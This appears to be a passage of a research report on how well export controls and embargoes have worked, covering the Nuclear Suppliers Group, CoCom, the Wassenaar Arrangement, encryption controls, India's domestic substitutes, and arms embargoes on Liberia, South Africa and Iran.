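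Gheorghe argues that the group then kept Romania from obtaining the help it needed to build an industrial plant. That may be true, but Romania turned to a purely civilian programme only after the revolution of December 1989 overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. A new government might have made that choice even if suppliers had been willing to help.

### Other explanations for the slowdown

Early (2020), reviewing Gheorghe's article, finds it persuasive that relations between the great powers affect what buyers can get, but he thinks the overall trend has a simpler explanation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members, regional treaties created zones free of nuclear weapons, and in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control sensitive exports. Suppliers also learned from experience. The United States had promoted nuclear exports in the 1950s without fully understanding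 the risk, but after India's test no supplier could be that relaxed. On this view, sales of sensitive plants would have fallen even without a cartel.

The number of governments that wanted the technology also fell. Gheorghe counted twelve states between 1975 and 1980 that were seeking nuclear weapons or were able, or nearly able, to make them quickly. By 2014 only Saudi Arabia was still trying to gain that ability. Some governments may have given up because nobody would sell to them. Others may have felt safer, or decided that treaty membership and good relations with the United States were worth more. Gheorghe says that a cartel makes success less likely but does not necessarily stop states from wanting weapons, so this decline supports Early at least as much as it supports her.

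Civilian nuclear exports may even have helped limit the spread of weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) accepts that nuclear energy programmes increase a state's technical capacity to build a bomb, but argues that they also make a parallel weapons programme more likely to be detected. If he is right, selling reactors under inspection may have restrained some buyers more than refusing to sell would have.

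Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, extends her argument to more than thirty states that sought the bomb, only ten of which acquired it. She presents Brazil and Iraq as latecomers that supplier discipline stopped. Iraq is a doubtful example because it bought nuclear-related goods illicitly on a large scale, and other states discovered its programme only after defeating Iraq in a war.

### Can states manage without imports?

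A more basic objection is that a lack of technology may no longer be what holds most states back. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examined how centrifuges were developed in 20 countries. He concluded that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. Secret American and British government studies had supported the same conclusion. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

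In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s, when the barrier "slowly disappeared". The suppliers were organising their cartel in the same years. If he is right, many states that did not build nuclear weapons after 1990 could have, so technology denial cannot be the main reason so few did. He points out that most of the countries that developed centrifuges on their own, such as Italy and Sweden, never made a bomb. He attributes their restraint to economic and security ties with the United States and to international norms.

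Kemp studied countries that had centrifuge programmes. His sample would not include a government that thought the task was hopeless and never started, so the success of those that tried may overstate what other countries could do.

Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all used foreign centrifuge technology, although Kemp argues that they could have developed their own. They probably imported it to save time or reduce the risk of failure. If so, a restriction could have delayed even a government able to succeed alone. Kemp would keep export controls because he thinks they limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a weapon, and make work harder for states that organise research badly, as Libya did and Iraq may have.

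South Korea and Romania could not replace the reprocessing technology that foreign suppliers withheld. South Korean scientists also tried enriching uranium in a laboratory, but soon realised that this could not produce enough for a bomb. Neither case shows that home production was easy in the 1970s and 1980s. But a government needs only one route to a bomb. If it can build basic centrifuges, denying it a reprocessing plant will change how it proceeds, and perhaps how long it takes, but will not stop it from getting the weapon. When France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the reprocessing plant, Pakistan already had an enrichment programme under way, and it had working centrifuges the next year.

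Much of the disagreement between Gheorghe and Kemp comes from their asking different questions. Gheorghe explains which governments acquired nuclear weapons, and most of those used imports. Kemp asks what a determined government could do if every supplier refused, a situation few governments have faced.

### Outside suppliers and favoured buyers

Pakistan later became a supplier itself, and North Korea and Iran obtained its enrichment technology. Gheorghe holds that this technology enabled North Korea to become a nuclear state and Iran to reach the threshold of becoming one. When Khan's network came to light in 2004, Pakistani officials blamed the network for the transfers. Experts have suspected that the government was involved, because it had shown an interest in exporting centrifuges.

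Gheorghe takes the two cases as evidence that the group was effective, since both buyers had to go outside it. They are good evidence of discipline among members, but much weaker evidence that the group kept nuclear technology from states that wanted it, because the buyers still got it. The only new nuclear state after 1991 had help from Pakistan, a supplier outside the group that had built its own industry with European parts while the group was not meeting. Once Khan's designs had left Urenco, the suppliers could not get them back, and Pakistan could pass them on.

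The United States tried to recruit suppliers outside the group. After the Cold War it succeeded with Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, but not with India, Iran, Israel, Libya, North Korea or Pakistan. Gheorghe considers all six holdouts capable of selling enrichment or reprocessing technology. She argues that few buyers dared to deal with them because the United States and other members would immediately put pressure on anyone who did.

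Members also supplied buyers who did not meet the group's conditions, and India gained most. In 1994, two years after the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of export, Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a power plant to India raised concerns that members were not keeping their commitments. In 2008 the group exempted India from the condition, and the United States and India concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement that October.

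The suppliers granted the exemption openly, so it was not cheating in Stigler's sense, which involves secret sales. The group decides by consensus, so every member had to at least let the change pass. India could now buy from the suppliers again, 34 years after its nuclear test led them to organise. It still had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up its nuclear weapons, so the suppliers relaxed the restriction without achieving its purpose. A consensus rule protects a restriction only while at least one member is willing to offend the others by blocking an exception.

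The same rule has so far kept India out of the group. The group began to consider admitting India in 2011, with American and Russian support. China has opposed this and favours admitting Pakistan instead. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the group has turned down both countries because neither is a party to the treaty.

China has sold nuclear technology, including reactors, to Pakistan. Gheorghe regards these sales as undermining one of the group's key rules, that members should not supply states outside the treaty. She attributes China's policy to the commercial benefits of nuclear exports rather than a desire to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The exemption for India probably made the sales harder to oppose, since the other members had already shown that they would set the rule aside for a country they wanted as a partner. India and Pakistan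 both had nuclear weapons before these exceptions, so the sales to them are evidence of weak discipline within the group but not of new states getting the bomb.

### The group in 2026

The group is still active. In a presentation to treaty members in May 2026, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) described guidelines that now include "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for goods on neither of its control lists. Speaking for the Argentine chair, Tropepi (2026) reported in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* that members had agreed changes to the lists after their meetings in 2023, 2024 and 2025. They had also completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided to keep the existing arrangements.

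Russia and the Western members have therefore continued to agree on technical matters despite the war in Ukraine. This is only weak evidence against the paralysis that Gheorghe feared, because a government gives up much less by amending the description of a component than by turning down a reactor contract.

Buyers still resent export controls, a problem that worried France in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its parties a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing states argue that the controls infringe it. The United States replies that the right is conditional. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how China, although a member of the group, took these complaints to a new forum, the UN General Assembly, by sponsoring resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Each passed with more support than the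 last. Governments that consider the rules unfair have less reason to apply them if they become suppliers themselves.

Gheorghe predicts that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia will revive competition over sensitive sales and sharply increase the number of nuclear states. Early regards this prediction as the most distinctive part of her theory, and in 2020 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years to test. Saudi Arabia may provide a first indication. It obtained a research reactor from Argentina in 2015 by exploiting competition between suppliers, and by 2019 it was also seeking power reactors and enrichment technology. Gheorghe expected that if the United States or Russia insisted on strict conditions, Riyadh could turn to China for easier ones, and the others would then be tempted to relax theirs. Her prediction would gain support if a member sold Saudi Arabia an enrichment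 plant on weak terms, whereas if all of them kept refusing while their rivalry grew, the group would have held together better than her theory allows.

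## How well did controls on dual-use technology hold, from CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement?

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, covered a much broader set of goods than the Nuclear Suppliers Group does. Through it, the United States and its allies tried during the Cold War to keep militarily useful computers, machine tools and electronics from the Soviet Union, its allies and China. CoCom probably slowed the Soviet military's access to Western technology, though nobody has measured by how much, and a good deal of restricted technology still got through. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has looser rules and includes Russia, which has blocked several important new controls since 2022.

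### How CoCom worked

CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven members. When it closed in March 1994, its 17 members were most of the NATO countries, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that the founders had ever written their agreement down.

CoCom's members kept three control lists, for munitions, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods, and most of their work concerned the third. A company that wanted to sell a listed good to a communist country applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked CoCom for an exception, and delegates in Paris considered these requests every week. Any member could veto a request, but no law obliged a government to obey a veto. A government could also declare a "national interest exception"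 and go ahead anyway. An American official told OTA that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years.

At first the United States could threaten its allies with a large financial loss if they broke the embargo. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods. In the earlier model of refusal, the penalty s was large compared with the profit m. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and Washington never carried out the threat. But the allies still considered CoCom useful in 1979. West German and French officials told OTA that, for purely commercial reasons, companies watched for forbidden sales by their foreign competitors. CoCom thus had some of the mutual monitoring that Stigler thought a cartel needs.

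All CoCom members agreed on withholding weapons, but they disagreed about civilian goods. American officials generally wanted broader and deeper restrictions than their allies did (Mastanduno 1990, *CoCom and American Export Control Policy*). By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958.

Members rarely refused an exception outright. The table gives OTA's figures for four years, with the percentages calculated from them.

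| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | 0.9% |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | 1.2% |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 | 3.4% |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 | 2.9% |

These figures probably make CoCom look laxer than it was. Companies had little reason to submit requests they expected to lose, and the requests withdrawn in 1976 were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that members approved. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. It was also the main source of requests, because it led the world in computers. But governments kept some awkward cases away from the committee. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt with the other governments directly.

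Discipline within CoCom improved after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The United States persuaded the other members to stop making exceptions for the Soviet Union on goods under the general embargo, and members later tightened licensing and updated the list. By 1987 a panel of the US National Academies considered CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" in *Balancing the National Interest*. Mastanduno's history, *Economic Containment*, also treats it as a case of effective cooperation between governments.

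### What the Soviet Union got anyway

CoCom aimed to deny the Soviet bloc military technology "or at least to delay" it, in the words of the National Academies. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), by a second National Academies panel, reviewed evidence on leaks, some of it classified, and described four routes: espionage, illegal sales by Western companies, diversion through third countries, and legal purchases from countries outside CoCom. From 1976 to 1980, the Soviet collection programme met more than 3,500 specific requirements for hardware and documents. The Soviets estimated that about 70% of the items were subject to Western export controls. By 1990, diversion and legal purchases accounted for most of the successful acquisitions.

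The 1987 panel had already identified exports to third countries as the weakest part of the controls. Some non-members agreed to stop the re-export of goods from CoCom countries, but most refused to control exports of goods their own companies made. Diversion was profitable, and many non-member governments enforced controls weakly or did not see the Soviet Union as a threat. CoCom members' own checks also varied, and few investigated a buyer before granting a licence.

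The most notorious illegal sale was of machines for cutting quieter submarine propellers. The Soviet Union was looking for them in 1980, but no CoCom member could legally supply them. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold them anyway, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg provided the computer controls. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* records an order in April 1981 for four machines costing $17.4 million, placed through a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB. The machines arrived in late 1983 and early 1984. Lawyers hired by Toshiba later found that the sale had approval "at the highest level" of the subsidiary, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

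The Pentagon said undoing the damage would cost at least $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. That is nearly 60 times the price of the four machines. Toshiba countered that the Soviets already had French equipment for the same purpose. If so, Toshiba's sale did less harm, but only because CoCom's controls had already failed to keep such equipment from the Soviets.

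The sale was detected so late that a three-year time limit had passed before the Japanese authorities made arrests, and prosecutors could not bring charges over the machines themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that a Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives in 1988 for supplying parts and software afterwards. Congress then passed a law that barred companies convicted of such sales from the US market for two to five years. For a company with large American sales, that loss far exceeded the profit on one Soviet contract. The National Academies thought that heavier penalties and better compliance had limited the number of illegal sales by 1990, but had no precise count.

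Despite all this, US defence and intelligence agencies estimated in 1990 that the Soviet Union was at least 5 to 10 years behind in most key technologies. They put the United States ahead in 15 of 20 militarily important fields, compared with 13 in 1986. Export controls can't account for the whole gap, because Soviet industry also had trouble spreading and applying the technology it did obtain. A few smuggled machines could remove a bottleneck in one weapons factory, as the propeller case suggests, but they could not modernise a whole industry. The controls were therefore probably more effective at restricting goods the Soviets needed in quantity than goods they needed only a few of.

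### A looser successor

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996, after the end of the Cold War removed CoCom's target. It began with 33 members and now has 42, including Russia, Ukraine, India and the United States. China applied to join, but its application stalled because members had doubts about its exports. The arrangement has no named target. Its members agree to be open about their sales of arms and dual-use goods and to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons.

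Members lost the power to veto each other's sales. They share control lists, but NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that each government has discretion over whether to follow the agreed restrictions on transfers. One member can therefore license a sale that another would refuse. Consensus now matters mainly for the lists, and a new entry has to pass through several steps:

1. A member proposes an entry, usually with a technical threshold above which a product will need a licence.
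2. Specialists from the member states negotiate the wording in the Experts Group.
3. The Plenary, which normally meets once a year in December, adopts the entry if every member agrees.
4. Each member writes the entry into its own law and decides which exports to license.

Any member can block an entry at the second or third step, and the entry's supporters then usually have to wait for the next year's Plenary. The states that wrote CoCom's lists were all on the same side, but Wassenaar's members include Russia. Many other members now direct export controls at Russia, and it can block new entries that would make those controls more uniform.

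Russia has not blocked every change. In 2022 members agreed to control supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. They could not agree to control quantum computers or much of the equipment for making advanced chips, which many Western governments considered more urgent.

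Expelling Russia would also require consensus, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. In January 2024 American and European officials discussed whether to exclude it or carry on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". An analysis described in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) found that Russia values its seat partly because it can veto proposals that might harm its economic or security interests. The allies kept meeting within Wassenaar and began adopting the blocked controls at home, but did not set up a replacement.

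### How the allies got round Russia's veto

Several EU countries, including France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy and Germany, have added controls on emerging technologies to their national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These lists differ in wording and coverage, and because goods move freely within the EU, exporters can get around the stricter countries' controls by going through the least strict member state. A company in a country that doesn't control some quantum component can buy it from a country that does, then export it from the EU without a licence. The European Commission calls this "forum shopping".

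A common EU list was the obvious remedy, but the Commission may add items only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the export control groups or under treaties. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* reported that in May 2024 EU ministers backed looking for a way to adopt controls that Russia had blocked.

EU member states found a way to control items that Wassenaar had not adopted, without changing the law. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and the Commission treated these shared commitments as enough. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) added the items to the list that binds all 27 member states, including Cyprus, which isn't in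 Wassenaar.

The EU's new entries covered quantum computers, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips and industrial 3D printers, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). They took effect in November 2025, more than three years after Russia invaded Ukraine. Britain added similar entries that December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Russia's veto thus delayed common European controls by years but did not prevent them, and countries with national lists had acted sooner.

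The EU repeated the method in September 2026, when it announced an update combining changes the international groups had agreed in 2025 with further commitments its member states had accepted on their own. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists equipment for inspecting the masks used in chipmaking and for cleaning single wafers among the additions. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). National lists continue alongside it. The Commission published a compilation of them in July 2026, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that one member state may require a licence for goods on another's list.

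The common list closes a gap among European suppliers, but it cannot stop a Chinese company from selling the same equipment, and it does not bind the United States, Japan or South Korea. Cooperation with Washington has also become harder. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contact with foreign governments. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* nevertheless found no significant effort to dismantle the existing agreements during 2025. Governments can still use Wassenaar to work out the technical details of controls, even when they must adopt those controls elsewhere. Its next Plenary is due in December 2026.

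### Foreign availability and encryption software

Officials use the term "foreign availability" when an outside supplier offers an equivalent product. The Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers from Taiwan or South Korea before CoCom decontrolled most of them in 1990. The United States had a formal process for identifying such goods, but the National Academies found it costly, contentious and rarely able to remove a control in time. CoCom also required unanimity, so one objection could keep an obsolete entry on the list. The 1987 panel warned that other members might then support the control in name but enforce it loosely.

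Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, was an extreme case. Until the end of 1996, the United States classed most strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days using a network of ordinary workstations. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key was far too long to find by trying every value.

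The restriction depended on keeping strong encryption software inside the United States, and that failed quickly. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, for free, and copies soon appeared abroad. The US government investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then it could not recall PGP, just as Urenco could not recall the centrifuge designs that Khan had taken.

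Foreign companies were also writing their own encryption products. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. They judged these products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones. At least 167 used strong algorithms, so a foreign government could buy strong encryption from outside the United States.

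The United States relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. It moved commercial encryption off the munitions list at the end of 1996, and from January 2000 it allowed companies to export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. One reason was that encryption was available from foreign suppliers, which strengthened American software companies' complaints that they were losing sales. Online commerce also needed strong encryption, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the controls on publishing source code violated free speech. Wassenaar members agreed in 1998 to restrict mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but they dropped the limit two years later.

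While the controls lasted, many people outside the United States used the weak export versions of American browsers because they received those by default. But the controls only briefly delayed governments that were willing to look for something better. Encryption software is the closest precedent for an open-weight model, which is just as easy to copy. However, encryption ran on an ordinary personal computer, whereas the largest AI models need far more computing power, which suppliers may still be able to withhold.

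In 2013 Wassenaar members agreed to control surveillance systems and software for breaking into computers. When the United States proposed rules in 2015 to implement the controls, security researchers objected that the wording would also cover tools they used to find and report weaknesses. In March 2016 the US government accepted that members needed to renegotiate the text, and the members later added exemptions for that work. Meanwhile, European governments had applied the original version, so companies in different member states faced different rules for the same product.

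### Two Indian attempts at home production

India lost access to a supercomputer and to rocket technology within a few years of each other. It built its own each time, with very different results.

In the 1980s India wanted a powerful American Cray supercomputer for research. The United States feared that India might use it for nuclear weapons work and in 1987 offered only a less powerful model, for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a new computing centre in 1988 and gave it three years to develop an alternative. The centre completed its first PARAM supercomputer in 1991. Its engineers linked many small processors instead of copying the Cray's design. The restriction on the finished machine did not cover these processors, which the centre bought from Inmos, a British company.

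The rocket engine took much longer. In January 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic engines, and the technology to make them, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn extremely cold liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and can lift heavier satellites than India's rockets could then carry. The United States said the deal broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Russia had not joined, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on Glavkosmos and India's space agency. Russia gave way in 1993, under pressure from the sanctions and in return for access to the commercial launch market and a role in the American space station programme. It agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology.

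| | Supercomputer | Cryogenic engine |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 1987 | 1993 |
| Indian programme began | 1988 | 1994 |
| What India could still import | A weaker Cray and British processors | Finished Russian engines |
| First successful Indian version | 1991 | January 2014, after a failed flight in 2010 |
| Time from denial to success | About 4 years | About 20 years |

Neither interval measures only the delay that the restriction caused. India would have needed time to learn to build cryogenic engines even with Russian help, and some of the 20 years may reflect its own technical and management problems. It also launched a rocket with an imported Russian engine in 2001, so the denial delayed its launches less than its ability to build its own engines. For the supercomputer, four years may overstate how long India lacked adequate computing for some tasks, since the weaker Cray arrived in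 the meantime. But the early PARAM did not fully replace the machine India had wanted, because programmers had to rewrite their software to run on many processors at once.

The availability of parts probably explains much of the difference. Indian engineers could buy a supercomputer's hardest-to-make components on the open market and concentrate on connecting them. For the engine, they had to master the materials, pumps and testing themselves, and the finished Russian engines didn't come with that knowledge. Suppliers who withhold a finished product but keep selling its main components will therefore probably delay a buyer less than those who also withhold the know-how to make it.

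## How do governments under arms embargoes get weapons?

Governments under arms embargoes usually get rifles and ammunition. Many countries have surplus stocks of both, and one cargo plane can deliver tonnes of them. Combat aircraft, warships and air defence systems are harder to obtain, because few countries make them and they need specialised spare parts for decades. A government that wants these has to find a state willing to supply them, keep its old equipment going, or build its own arms industry.

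### What 27 UN embargoes achieved

Fruchart and colleagues studied all 27 mandatory UN embargoes from 1990 to 2006. Researchers at SIPRI wrote case studies of arms deliveries under 17 of them, while a team at Uppsala University rated each target's behaviour year by year. The two teams concluded that the embargoes had not stopped the flow of small arms and ammunition. Sprague (2006) also found, in *UN arms embargoes*, that none of the 13 UN embargoes in force over the previous ten years had stopped weapons from reaching their targets.

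Haiti may be an exception. Fruchart and colleagues report a consensus that its military junta received no unauthorised arms under the 1993 embargo, despite allegations that US agencies supplied paramilitary groups there. But the embargo had to hold for only 15 months before American troops landed and the junta fell.

Most of the smuggled weapons were ones that armies no longer needed after the Cold War, and many came from European stockpiles. Brokers arranged the sales with forged or misused end-user certificates, the documents in which a government confirms it is the final buyer. Embargo targets in West and Central Africa often paid with rights to diamonds or timber. Neighbouring states also helped when they had a stake in the war.

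The UN did little to enforce its arms embargoes in the early years. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber report in *Sanctions Sans Commitment* (2002) that the committee overseeing the Somali embargo rarely met. The embargo on Liberia began in November 1992, but the Security Council did not set up a committee for it until April 1995. By 2007 the only state the Council had punished for breaking an embargo was Liberia, which had armed rebels in Sierra Leone.

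Some of the Security Council's permanent members also worked against embargoes they had approved. The embargo on the former Yugoslavia favoured Serb forces, who had inherited most of the old army's weapons. The United States tried to have it lifted and tacitly approved secret Iranian deliveries to the Bosnian government. Elaborate international monitoring did little to stop the arms, because several states wanted them delivered.

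The table gives Fruchart and colleagues' figures for changes in behaviour, counting each embargo once for every year it was in force. The numbers of years with an improvement, and all the figures in the row on proliferation and terrorism, are calculated from their percentages.

| Embargo years | Number | With improved behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All embargoes | 127 | 32 | 25% |
| Embargoes over weapons proliferation or terrorism | 27 | 3 | 11% |
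| Embargoes to restore a government's authority or end a war | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| The same, with UN peacekeepers present | 51 | 24 | 47% |
| Any embargo whose target could use few borders without permission | 55 | 20 | 36% |

These shares don't measure the embargoes' effect, because the study didn't compare the targets with similar governments that faced no embargo. The result for borders is consistent with neighbours being important, but Fruchart and colleagues acknowledge that a target that has begun to comply may have less need to smuggle. Sudden changes of leadership were more strongly associated with better behaviour than the embargoes were.

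### How legal sales can fall while weapons still arrive

Erickson (2013), in *Stopping the legal flow of weapons*, tested whether states that commit to an embargo reduce their own authorised exports. She compared sales by 22 leading suppliers to 189 potential buyers from 1981 to 2004. Suppliers without an embargo sold small arms to a given buyer in about a third of years, and an embargo lowered the chance of a sale in a given year by about 6 percentage points. Embargoes also significantly reduced sales of major weapons such as aircraft and armoured vehicles.

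Compliance was therefore more common than the well-known violations suggest, even though no international body reliably punished violators. But it varied over time. Full embargoes had a significant effect on small arms exports only from about 1995, and their effect on major weapons weakened slightly after 2001. Some breaches were serious. By 1989, Britain, Spain, Italy and West Germany had all broken their own restrictions on arms for Iraq.

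Erickson's figures leave out smuggling, which hardly appears in official records. DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2009), in *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, looked for signs of it in the share prices of 153 arms makers. They identified 18 events that suddenly intensified or eased fighting in eight countries under UN embargo. If a company is secretly selling to one side, and well-informed investors know it, worse fighting should raise its share price. A company that obeys the embargo should, if anything, lose value when fighting worsens, because a longer war delays when it can sell there again.

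DellaVigna and La Ferrara found that when fighting worsened in countries under embargo, shares in arms companies based in less corrupt countries fell by about 0.5% over three days, after adjustment for the wider market. Shares in those based in more corrupt countries rose by about 1.1%. The two groups reacted similarly to events in countries that were not under embargo, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the companies explains the result. They estimated that illegal trade earned a typical violator between $1 million and $3 million a year.

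The method identifies a pattern among companies but can't prove that any one of them broke the law. It also can't distinguish a company that smuggled weapons itself from one that sold to a dealer who did. But the falling share prices of companies in less corrupt countries are evidence that embargoes reduced those companies' sales. If everyone had ignored the embargoes, investors would have had no reason to expect those companies to lose from a longer war.

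Some of the weapons may travel through neighbouring countries. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, compared countries bordering embargoed war zones with countries bordering war zones not under embargo. From 1960 to 2018, having a neighbour under embargo was associated with a rise of more than 70% in a country's arms imports. The same exporters sold less to the embargoed state and more to its neighbours.

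Bove and Böhmelt have no direct evidence that the extra weapons crossed the border. The neighbours may have been arming themselves against a threat, although they were no more likely to become involved in an interstate war. The main data cover major weapons, including aircraft and ships, which are harder to pass on secretly than rifles, but Bove and Böhmelt report similar results for small arms.

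These findings are compatible because each study measured a different part of the trade. Suppose a government imports 100 truckloads of weapons a year, all legally. An embargo stops 80 of these, and smugglers replace 40. Legal sales have fallen by 80%, smuggling has grown from nothing to two-thirds of the supply, and the embargo has failed to stop the flow. Yet the government gets 60 truckloads, 40% fewer than before. *A quantitative analysis of arms embargoes* (Brzoska, 2009) estimates that UN, EU and US embargoes reduced targets' arms imports by a similar amount, 39%.

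### Ammunition and helicopters in Liberia

The size of the reduction varies greatly by type of weapon. Nearly all the recorded violations in West Africa involved small arms and ammunition, and attempts to obtain anything larger were easier to detect. In 2000 the Liberian government of Charles Taylor tried to buy two helicopter gunships from Kyrgyzstan. A broker in neighbouring Guinea provided Guinean end-user certificates and had the helicopters sent to Slovakia for "minor repairs". One apparently left Slovakia that August, but the Slovak authorities detained the other in February 2001. A month later, Moldova's security services stopped the same broker from sending Liberia two transport helicopters.

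Rifles last for decades and many countries make ammunition that fits them, but armies use up ammunition quickly, so even a brief interruption in supply can matter. Fruchart and colleagues found that ammunition shortages during Liberia's first civil war coincided with peace talks, and that fighting resumed once new shipments arrived. In August 2003, peacekeepers in Monrovia seized arms and ammunition reportedly meant for Charles Taylor's forces. Accounts of the amount range from 10 to 22 tonnes. Taylor left office that month. The embargo probably contributed to his departure, but so did the rebels attacking the capital, who were still receiving supplies.

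Governments depend on suppliers for longer when they buy aircraft. A fighter needs engine parts, electronics and missiles designed for that model, often from the country that built it. An air force that loses its supplier can use its stocks and then strip some aircraft to repair others, so the number it can fly may decline for years after deliveries stop. An embargo can therefore seem to fail at first but weaken the air force later.

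### South Africa after 1977

South Africa had years to prepare for its mandatory embargo. The Security Council called for a voluntary one in 1963, and Britain and the United States largely stopped selling South Africa weapons soon afterwards, but France kept selling. By November 1977, when the Council made the embargo mandatory, South Africa had French Mirage fighters, helicopters and submarines.

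South Africa also had licences to make foreign designs, including a French armoured car and an Italian jet. The 1977 resolution banned new licences, but it only called on states to review existing ones with a view to ending them. South African factories could therefore keep making weapons they already knew how to make.

Israel became South Africa's most important partner. It had agreed to supply missile boats before the 1977 UN embargo, and South Africa based its standard army rifle on an Israeli design. Israeli engineers later helped rebuild old Mirages as a more modern fighter, the Cheetah, which South Africa unveiled in 1986.

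That year the US Congress demanded a report on countries that were breaking the embargo, with a view to ending American military aid to them. Israel, which depended on this aid, announced in March 1987 that it would sign no new military contracts with South Africa, though it let existing ones run. In the earlier model of refusal, Congress had greatly increased the penalty s. Congress acted almost nine years after the embargo became mandatory, by which time South Africa had acquired much of the know-how it wanted.

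South Africa also bought weapons covertly. In the late 1970s Space Research Corporation, a company run by the Canadian artillery designer Gerald Bull, supplied it with gun barrels, technical help and tens of thousands of long-range shells. Some of the shipments went through Antigua. Bull later served several months in an American prison. Armscor, the state arms company, used his technology to develop the G5, a howitzer that could fire further than most Western guns of the time. South Africa later sold the gun to Iraq.

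The G5 shows how useful leaked know-how can be. Shells alone would eventually have run out, but the design let South Africa make its own guns and ammunition and compete for arms sales with the countries that had refused to sell to it. In 1984 the Security Council responded by asking states not to buy South African weapons.

Armscor could not replace everything the embargo blocked. It produced good artillery, armoured vehicles and missiles, but never a new fighter, and in 1991 South Africa cancelled a project to develop one. The embargo had also led France to cancel two submarines and two corvettes it was building for the South African navy. In 1984 the air force retired its ageing British maritime patrol planes and had to use converted transport aircraft, which were much less capable.

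These gaps mattered in Angola in 1987 and 1988, when South African pilots faced newer Soviet-built MiG-23s. Commanders used their Mirages cautiously, partly because they could not replace any they lost. South Africa agreed to withdraw from the war in 1988. The weakness of its air force was probably one reason, along with the cost of the war, Cuban reinforcements and American diplomacy.

The embargo thus had little lasting effect on the weapons available to South Africa's army and police, which enforced apartheid at home. It did more harm to the air force and navy. It is harder to judge how much the embargo contributed to the end of apartheid, because foreign banks had also stopped lending and domestic opposition had grown.

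### Iran's shortage of spare parts in the 1980s

Iran under the Shah had been one of the largest buyers of American weapons. It had more than 400 combat aircraft, including 79 F-14s, a fighter that only the United States also had. The US government stopped deliveries after Iranian militants took its embassy staff hostage in November 1979. Ten months later Iraq invaded, and Iran had to fight a long war with weapons whose manufacturers would not support them.

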